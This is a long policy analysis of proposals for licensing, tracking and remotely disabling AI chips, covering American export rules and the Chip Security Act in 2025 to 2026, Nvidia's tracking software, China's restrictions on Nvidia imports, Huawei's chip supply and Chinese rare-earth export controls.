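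A licence that needs renewal is more dangerous for an honest owner than a stop command, because a broken cable or a failure at the licensing office could shut down the owner's chips. The same fault would have no effect on chips that stop only on command. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, for example several days, to restore communication through another channel such as a satellite link or a courier.

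Several features not intended as kill switches could also be used to disable chips remotely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their second processor could block a chip that had not installed a firmware update for, say, three months. This would keep security and rules up to date, but whoever signs the updates could withhold them from one country, or issue one that imposed a licence. They also suggest that a chip could restrict itself if it failed to confirm its location with a landmark. The operator of the landmarks could then shut down a particular chip by not responding to it.

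A location lock would also stop some chips by accident. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to time replies over mobile networks, warns against permanently disabling a chip after one failed check, because ordinary delays would make some honest owners' chips fail too. If 100,000 chips were checked every hour and one honest reply in a thousand was too slow, about 100 chips would fail every hour without having moved. *5G CATS* therefore proposes short "execution leases", under which a chip that fails a check pauses until it passes the next one.

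Nvidia denies that its chips have a function for disabling them remotely. It told Wccftech that its tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, is optional, shows the country in which a chip is operating and contains no kill switch. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* said it was unclear whether Nvidia could disable hardware remotely. The service's published code supports Nvidia's account of it, but does not show what the underlying firmware can do.

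### An export ban and a refusal to renew

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips that each last five years, bought at a steady rate. If the controlling state bans new sales, the country loses about 20,000 chips a year as the oldest wear out. Now suppose every chip needs a 30-day licence, with renewal dates spread evenly over the month. If the controlling state refuses all renewals, about 3,300 chips stop working every day.

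| Time since the decision | Chips still running after a ban on new sales | Chips still running after a refusal to renew |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 99,200 | 50,000 |
| 30 days | 98,400 | 0 |
| 1 year | 80,000 | 0 |
| 2½ years | 50,000 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |

The refusal works about 60 times faster, the ratio of a chip's five-year life to the licence's 30 days. The difference would probably be larger at first, because the chips that wear out first are the oldest and usually the slowest. In its first year, a ban would remove less than a fifth of the country's computing power. Under a ban, the country would fall behind mainly because others kept buying better chips. It would have years to find another supplier, rather than a month, which is too short to build anything. South Korea showed with its chemicals that two years can be enough.

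The length of the licence determines how much warning the dependent state gets. With one-year licences, half the chips would still be running six months after renewals stopped, which would give diplomats time to settle the dispute. With one-day licences, all the chips would stop within a day. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip without a licence falls back to 1 percent of its performance, so a country with 100,000 chips would be left with the equivalent of 1,000. Petrie and colleagues propose a gentler fallback, which they liken to a bill of rights, under which small clusters and approved uses would always remain possible. A hospital could keep running an approved model even though the country had lost the ability to train new ones.

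If only the chips sold in the last two years had the feature, refusing licences would stop 40,000 chips and leave 60,000 running. So a controlling state that introduced licences would gain power over the country gradually, as the country replaced old equipment, and the country would have some time to notice and buy elsewhere.

Licences can also be used more selectively than a ban. Because each licence names a chip, the controlling state could stop the chips in a military laboratory but not those in a university, or stop a tenth of all the chips as a warning. It could restart the undamaged chips once the other government gave way. This makes a threat more useful in negotiations and may make it more believable. Refusing licences would cost the seller roughly the same future sales as a ban, since a country whose chips had just stopped would hardly order more, but it would do far more harm to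 the buyer. The seller's larger loss would come from other customers, who would have seen that their own chips could be stopped too.

### Who holds the signing keys

A chip checks only whether the right key signed its licence, not why a licence failed to arrive. Even if the official purpose is to stop smuggling, the holder of the key can refuse renewals over a tariff dispute, and the chips will stop working. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how people might share control over AI agents, therefore calls the licence signing key "the locus of governance authority".

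The published designs do not settle who would hold the key. CNAS mentions the manufacturer or a regulator, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* prefers a national regulator or a treaty body. Petrie treats the question as outside the scope of an engineering paper, but it is the most important one for a dependent state. If Nvidia held the key, the American government could try to direct its use by law, much as it used export controls to direct foundries in Taiwan that it did not own. If BIS held the key, it would not need the company's help. Some designs would divide control among several governments so that none could decide alone.

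A contract could still restrain the holder by guaranteeing renewal, and a court might enforce it. But a government that broke the contract could stop the chips long before any court reached a decision. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules for such chips could exert great power over their use with very little effort. They distinguish general rules, which apply to every chip alike, from licences, which the authority can refuse to one owner. A general limit on large training runs would be much harder to turn against a single country. The same authority might also be able to rewrite the rules, though, so this protection depends on how hard they are to change.

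Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would create a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable. He therefore rates the idea as speculative, even though he considers the engineering achievable.

### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia has a different objection, which is about security. In August 2025, its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure. Secure systems normally have several layers of protection so that one mistake does not bring down everything. With a switch that can disable every chip, one stolen key or one flaw in the mechanism could affect all of them. Nvidia pointed out that its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and called such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

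Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government access to them through key escrow, in which official bodies kept copies of the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and Nvidia added that users distrusted the system simply because the government had access. It also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It did not object to optional software that customers knowingly install, such as tools that monitor performance. The distinction between optional and imposed software is harder to maintain for the foreign cloud companies that will have to use Fleet Intelligence.

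The Clipper comparison fits operating licences only in part. Clipper's escrowed keys let the government read private messages, whereas a licensing key would let its holder stop a chip without revealing what the chip was working on. But both systems concentrate enormous power in a few secret keys, and both require foreign customers to trust a government that may not act in their interests. The comparison is weakest for location verification. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a backdoor is hidden, undocumented access, while a timed reply is a known function that reveals an approximate place. It also says that the bill it supports, the Chip Security Act, could not be read as requiring a kill switch. Both points are sound, but they defend only the location check.

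CNAS, which supports licences, argued in 2024 that on-chip controls needed neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and that privacy-preserving verification and operating licences would work better. To find weaknesses early, it recommended a public prize for anyone who discovered flaws in the security features of the AI chips then on sale. Its scheme was meant mainly for data-centre chips, which would leave out many of the scanners and cars on Nvidia's list, though a hospital that runs its software in a data centre would still be exposed. Petrie and colleagues, who also support licences, would make the whole design open source so that every government could inspect it.

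Petrie addresses the single point of failure most directly. He accepts that a thief with the private keys could issue unlimited licences, and that someone who destroyed every copy of them could disable the chips permanently. To prevent both, he would require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use a key, give different batches of chips different keys, and store backups in different places. In his main design the chips would contain only public keys, so taking one apart would not reveal any secrets.

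These precautions would make a catastrophe considerably less likely, and Nvidia already has to protect the keys it uses to sign its firmware. They can't remove the risk, because any system that can stop chips is worth an attacker's effort to take over. Requiring three parties to sign means a thief has to steal keys from all three, but it also lets any one of them block a renewal. The precautions are also aimed mainly at outsiders, while a dependent state has to worry about the lawful holder of the key too, who can stop its chips by not renewing their licenses.

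## American rules on AI chips abroad, 2025 to 2026

In early December 2026, no American law or regulation required an AI chip to have an off-switch. The measures of the previous two years dealt mainly with where exported chips ended up and who used them. Congress was about to vote on a tracking requirement, the Commerce Department had restricted the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign customers would have to run its tracking software.

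### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Their main concern was the smuggling of AI chips to China. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion reached China this way in 2024.

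That August the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, drafted a version to attach to the annual defence bill. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software that times a chip's replies to a landmark server, a periodic audit of the data centre, or a certificate from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Export licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with.

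The CAIS Action Fund emphasises that, under the draft's reporting duty, companies would hold the location data and notify the government only of suspected diversion or tampering. But the draft would also let the Commerce Department verify the location and ownership of exported chips itself, and keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it. The US government could use that record to see how much computing power each foreign customer had, which would help it catch smugglers and judge how badly a cut-off would hurt a particular country.

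The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It required a way of checking whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which is narrower than tracking every chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a blogger with no legal training, points out that audits would be only one of about four options and need only be "periodic". A data centre that knew when the auditors were coming could hide the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make visits at short notice. This is a serious weakness in audits, but timing a chip's replies to a landmark server would avoid it if the server could contact the chip at any moment.

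In July 2026 senior senators put the bill into the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They also added the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The measures could still be removed. A year earlier Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

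The politics changed in the autumn of 2026. US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer based in Singapore, had helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, and lawmakers were questioning the relationship between Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time.

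Scott then chaired a hearing at which Huang testified that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Huang also argued that China should be able to buy earlier generations of the technology so that it would remain dependent on American infrastructure. This is Hirschman's influence effect, but the policy would work only if China were willing to stay dependent knowing that this was the aim.

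The final House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it that week. The text includes all three chip bills, and The Business Times (2026), in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, expected Congress to pass them within days. As of 9 December, the Chip Security Act was not law. Negotiators can change a bill's wording at this stage, so the August 2025 draft and the March 2026 version are only a guide to what a final law would require.

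### Whether the Act could lead to a kill switch

Under the August draft, the Act could not be "construed as requiring" the Commerce Department to impose a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The department would not have to require location checks built into the hardware either.

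This draft clause would make clear that the Act does not require the department to demand a kill switch, but it would not stop the department from demanding one under some other power. A foreign buyer worried about remote disablement would want that possibility ruled out. The CAIS Action Fund describes the clause as an explicit ban on kill switches, which overstates its wording.

The draft would also give the department two years to study further mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of a chip and ways to serve any foreign-policy objective it considered appropriate. The department would have to examine their cost, their effect on performance and the risk of new security flaws. If it identified suitable mechanisms, it would have to make them compulsory within another two years. Because of the clause on kill switches, the department would not have to require one even if the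 study recommended it, but it is less clear whether it could choose to. On this timetable, a law passed in December 2026 would bring location checks by the end of 2027 and possibly further mechanisms by the end of 2030.

An early Senate version was more direct. It required the Commerce and Defense Departments to examine the feasibility of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, concludes that American manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That overstates the provision, which required only a study, though the departments would be studying a kill switch. The wording covers only smuggled chips, but that limit would be hard to build into the hardware, because a mechanism that can slow down a smuggled chip can normally do the same to one bought legally.

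### The dispute over tracking

Supporters argue that tracking would allow the United States to export more. If it cannot tell where chips go, it must either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. With reliable tracking, it could sell freely to customers who keep their chips where they promised. The August draft anticipates larger and faster shipments to partner countries and would have the department recommend looser export controls for chips with improved mechanisms. A dependent state would benefit by getting more chips, though it would also rely more on American hardware and reveal more about what it had.

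The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

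Foster's account is plausible, though it is one person's recollection and he wants the bill to pass. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and at the end of November the company decided to require foreign customers to use its own version. Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before any law required it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because only global use could provide that proof.

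Critics who raise security concerns have a better case. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that manufacturers would sell chips with the same tracking mechanism in the United States, so an attacker who found a flaw in it might be able to locate the chips in American military and infrastructure systems. It adds that a location check could not distinguish a chip in Google's Singapore cloud from one that a Chinese shell company was using in Singapore.

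The center also expects some countries to turn to Chinese suppliers if American chips come with tracking. The August draft would let the Commerce Department respond in two ways. It could apply the foreign direct product rule to foreign AI chips if that was necessary to keep American ones competitive. If untracked foreign chips still undermined the Act, it could waive the tracking requirement altogether. The drafters evidently saw that the United States can impose unwelcome conditions only while buyers have no other supplier.

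### The November 2026 rule on data centres

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in another country. In mid-November 2026, BIS issued a rule, effective 19 November, that it said was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

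Under the first main part of the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says chips sent there have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. The exemption gives local customers a reason to rent from American companies, which could leave them more exposed because a rented service is easier to cut off.

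The second part applies worldwide. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

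TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. The threshold in H100 chips is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit is equivalent to 758 H100s, which would fill about 95 servers with eight chips each. At the end of 2025, Nvidia was shipping that much computing power roughly every half-hour. A Chinese company could run a modest service abroad within the limit, but could not rent a cluster of many thousands of chips like those used to train the largest models. The limit also allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 of them would reach the threshold.

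Linked data centres that pool their resources count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. It has no minimum for American content, so the licence requirement still applies to a controlled American chip built into a foreign-made server.

The rule can affect chips already installed. If the owner starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, the change of use can require a licence, even if the owner took no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not "face future export restrictions".

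Suppose a Malaysian company owns 5,000 H100s and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese firm. If BIS refuses a licence, the Malaysian company has to cut the Chinese firm's rental to about 758 chips or risk its future supply. Its chips keep running, and it can rent the freed ones to someone else. The US government can forbid a particular use of the chips, but it depends on the owner to obey. An owner that needs the next generation of chips has a strong reason to do so.

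BIS also put pressure on governments. According to Stan, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. A country that fails to supervise a few data centres could therefore face limits on its exports to the United States. Linking trade to chip controls in this way resembles the combined threats that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe.

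The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change it. Morrison Foerster expects companies to question the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power across linked sites. The firm also says some of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are contestable.

### The rule that BIS withdrew

The same document rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different licence requirements for advanced chips. It would also have controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

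The replacement took 18 months and is less sweeping. It names five countries and one group of customers, and it drops the control on model weights. But it keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which much of the system depends on. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil planning a data centre in this period had to prepare for one set of rules, then learned that BIS would not enforce them, and finally had to apply for a licence under another. Data centres take years to pay for themselves, and when the terms change this fast, a dependent state can hardly count on any current American rule to last.

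### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for tracking and checking GPUs. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia presented the requirement as a measure against smuggling, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress. It also promised a new compliance chief who would report to both Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

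Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free. It checks each chip's location, condition and identity, and gives customers a map of their GPUs around the world (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia manages the service, so both it and the customer can see the data. The announcement, as Martin reports it, does not give the US government direct access. But the stated purpose is compliance with American export rules, and Nvidia would presumably report a chip that turned up in China. If the Chip Security Act became law with the reporting duty in the August draft, companies holding export licences would have to report credible evidence, so the government would learn what they know about their customers, at least in suspicious cases.

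Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The penalty for refusing is also partly unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Losing that status could make it harder to buy new chips or get support, but it would not stop the chips a company already has from working.

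International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia, will install Fleet Intelligence if this helps its customers obtain licences. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the BIS rule was "another hurdle" for honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks. He approved of measures against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". The need for a licence gives buyers a reason to accept Fleet Intelligence, although BIS has not made the software a condition of its licences.

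On 9 December Techkoll reported that Malaysia was building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology. The project is probably too large to be a response to a rule that was three weeks old, but the rule makes a second supplier more useful. Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have much the same incentive to find one, because each has to ask the United States for chips that an American company could install on its territory without a licence.

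### Which powers are in force

The table shows the position on 9 December 2026.

| Power | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse AI chips to buyers in the five named countries | BIS rule | In force, with an exemption for American companies |
| Restrict chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold | BIS rule | In force worldwide, with 90 days for existing services |
| Track the chips of foreign neoclouds | Nvidia | Announced, with no start date |
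| Require location checks or audits for exported AI chips | Chip Security Act | Before Congress |
| Stop an unlicensed chip from starting | Foster's planned bill | Not yet law |
| Disable an installed chip remotely | None of the three measures | Not required, and Nvidia denies having the function |

The existing powers therefore work through people and companies. BIS can refuse a licence, a supplier can withhold a shipment, and a data-centre owner can end a customer's access. Each step takes time and can be appealed, negotiated or disobeyed. An operating licence built into the chip would remove most opportunities to do so.

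In May 2025 Foster told Reuters he planned a bill directing regulators to stop chips from booting up if they lacked a proper export licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and a system would check it before a chip could connect. Such a law would be much closer to remote disablement than the Chip Security Act is.

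## China's response: distrust of American chips and controls on rare earths

In the summer of 2025, before any bill like Foster's had passed, Chinese officials cited American proposals for tracking and disabling chips as a reason to distrust the ones Nvidia was already selling in China, and the government steered companies towards Chinese hardware. China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, which it used that year against manufacturers in the United States and elsewhere.

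### The inquiry into Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower relative of the H100, for sale to China under American export controls. The Trump administration banned its sale in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor.

The CAC said in its statement that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not name the experts or present a test of an H20. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at an advisory firm, was sceptical because the announcement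 gave so little detail, according to a news report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

The American proposals were real, however. A week earlier the White House had published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification on advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. Geopolitechs considers this the most interesting part of the affair, because the CAC had never before acted against a foreign chip company over another government's plans.

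Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In early August the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Nvidia's H20 chips not safe for China* (2025). It is hard to see what proof would have been enough, since showing that a chip lacks a function is much harder than showing that it has one. Nvidia repeated its denial on 5 August, when it published its general case against built-in switches.

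The most detailed public version of the accusation is *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), published on 10 August by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It describes three ways to disable an H20. A circuit in the part that manages the chip's power could cut the supply after a set time or at a set temperature. The start-up program could check the chip's location or authorisation and block start-up if the check failed. An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use, could include a shutdown instruction. Because Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively in China, a hidden switch would harm few users elsewhere.

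All three are technically plausible, and the timer would work even in a data centre with no outside connection. But the article only shows what an engineer could build. The timer it describes would stop a chip after 500 hours of use, or about three weeks of constant use. Chinese companies had been running H20s for much longer than that, and the article does not mention any that stopped. A longer timer would be harder to rule out.

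Yuyuan Tantian also relied on the CNAS report about on-chip licences, which found that leading chips already contained many of the functions such a scheme would need. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many chips have one of those functions, a secure start-up process, simply to keep out altered firmware. The article also criticised the H20 for having only about 20 percent of the H100's computing power and falling short of a Chinese energy-saving standard. These complaints are unrelated to security but would be useful to someone who wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

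The summons itself imposed no penalty, and the fines under the laws the CAC cited were trivial for a company of Nvidia's size. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. In March 2023 the CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron, and less than two months later ruled that Micron's products had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them, and many other Chinese companies became wary of Micron. Nvidia's customers knew of this precedent, so the CAC could discourage purchases without proving anything.

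### Which government kept the chips out

The CAC had begun discouraging purchases before the summons. It told companies including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds, according to Notebookcheck. The immediate cause may have been an insulting remark by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said on 15 July that the United States wanted China to keep using its fourth-best AI chip. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that three Chinese regulators then stepped up their efforts to promote domestic chips.

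By August, Chinese authorities had sent notices urging a range of firms to avoid Nvidia's H20 chips, with the strongest wording reserved for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders; several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips (Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025)).

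In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has about six times the performance of the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million, at about $27,000 each, when the United States formally cleared the sales in January 2026. The clearance had several conditions, including a cap of half the number sold to American customers. The same week, Chinese customs officials told import agents that the H200 was not permitted, and other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. They gave no reasons, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

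The Chinese government relaxed this policy slowly. By July 2026 the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the chips. China's planning agency approved purchases case by case and wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

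Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending 25 October, equivalent to about 90,000 H200s at the earlier price. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

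The table separates the two governments' decisions.

| Period | Chip | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | H20 | Banned | No general block |
| From August 2025 | H20 | Allowed | Blocked in practice |
| January 2026 | H200 | Allowed with conditions | Blocked at customs |
| August to November 2026 | H200 | Licensed for about ten companies | Admitted in small numbers |
| Throughout | Blackwell generation | Restricted | Not put to the test |

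American export controls barred Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips, but they do not explain the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which the United States had agreed to sell and Chinese companies wanted to use.

### Fear of a switch and other motives

The guidance on government work is the best evidence that Chinese officials took the risk of a kill switch seriously. An enemy would gain most from stopping or spying on government systems, and ten days before the summons the Ministry of State Security had publicly recommended Chinese chips for sensitive posts. But the restrictions also covered internet companies that wanted chips for shopping, video and chatbots.

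Keeping chips in Hong Kong would not protect them from remote shutdown either, since an American company could disable them there as easily as in Shanghai. It would protect Huawei's market, because chips in storage would not compete with Huawei's. The Chinese government also wanted companies to reserve their H200s for training models and use Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. This makes sense both as industrial policy, because Chinese chips are least competitive in training, and as a precaution. If foreign chips stopped working during training, a company would lose time, but it could still use Chinese hardware to run models it had already trained.

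China had reason to worry about depending on American chips even if it did not believe they contained a hidden switch. It had seen the United States ban the H20 and then allow it again within three months, so it knew that future sales could stop at any time. AsiaOne attributes the H200 restrictions to concern about dependence on American technology, and LexisNexis carries a report that the government was trying to balance demand for chips against the growth of its own industry. Officials may also have wanted something to trade in negotiations.

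Fear of a remote kill switch was therefore probably a secondary motive for most of the restrictions, and a stronger one for those on government and military systems. If the CAC had been convinced that Americans could stop Nvidia's chips at will, the government probably would not have let several of the country's largest internet companies buy 10,000 each. The American tracking proposals still mattered, because they gave officials a respectable argument for a policy they wanted for other reasons. The Chip Security Act would strengthen that argument, because it could legally require tracking, one of the two capabilities that the CAC alleged.

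This retreat from imports is close to what Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model predicts, and it is raising Chinese companies' costs. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

### What Huawei can supply

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to American AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 of them in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. These numbers overstate what China could make by itself, because Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) that TSMC had made in Taiwan.

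In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out within nine months but thought SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, could take over. It estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei planned to distribute up to 1 million dies in 2025 and about 1.6 million in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

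Production is slow and wasteful, however. SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and an Ascend takes around eight months to make, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, as Tom's Hardware reports. High-bandwidth memory limits production most. Almost all of it comes from South Korean and American companies, though Huawei has begun designing its own. The Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, was to have 144 gigabytes of Huawei's memory, and the Ascend 960 is supposed to double the 950's computing power a year later (RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*).

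Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. In the count of shipments for the last quarter of 2025, Huawei's output was about 4.5 percent of Nvidia's. Both companies' output is growing, and although the two figures were calculated differently, they give no sign that Huawei is catching up.

The chips in Hong Kong show how much China is giving up. The 600,000 H200s were equivalent to more than a year of Huawei's production at its rate in the last quarter of 2025, when it shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s. In that count, an H200 equals an H100 because both perform the same number of operations per second.

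Software and reliability problems widen the gap. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, delayed a model in 2025 after it had trouble training on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were reluctant to switch to them completely, according to TechRadar. American export controls on chips gave Huawei customers, but controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limited how many it could serve. China's import restrictions then brought it more customers than it could supply.

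### Controls on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Small amounts of some of them make magnets much stronger or keep the magnets working at high temperatures. Manufacturers use these magnets in cars, wind turbines, missiles and the precision motors of chipmaking machines. By the higher of the usual estimates, China mines roughly 70 percent of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) gives the same figure for refining.

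China's share of refining matters more than its share of mining. Many countries have ore, but rare earths occur together and are so alike that separating them takes hundreds of chemical steps. A mine in another country may therefore have to send its ore to China.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets that contain them. The list includes dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working in hot engines. The rule applied to buyers everywhere, and officials decided each application separately, approving few at first. In May, Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. Exports recovered over the summer, after the American and Chinese governments reached a partial agreement.

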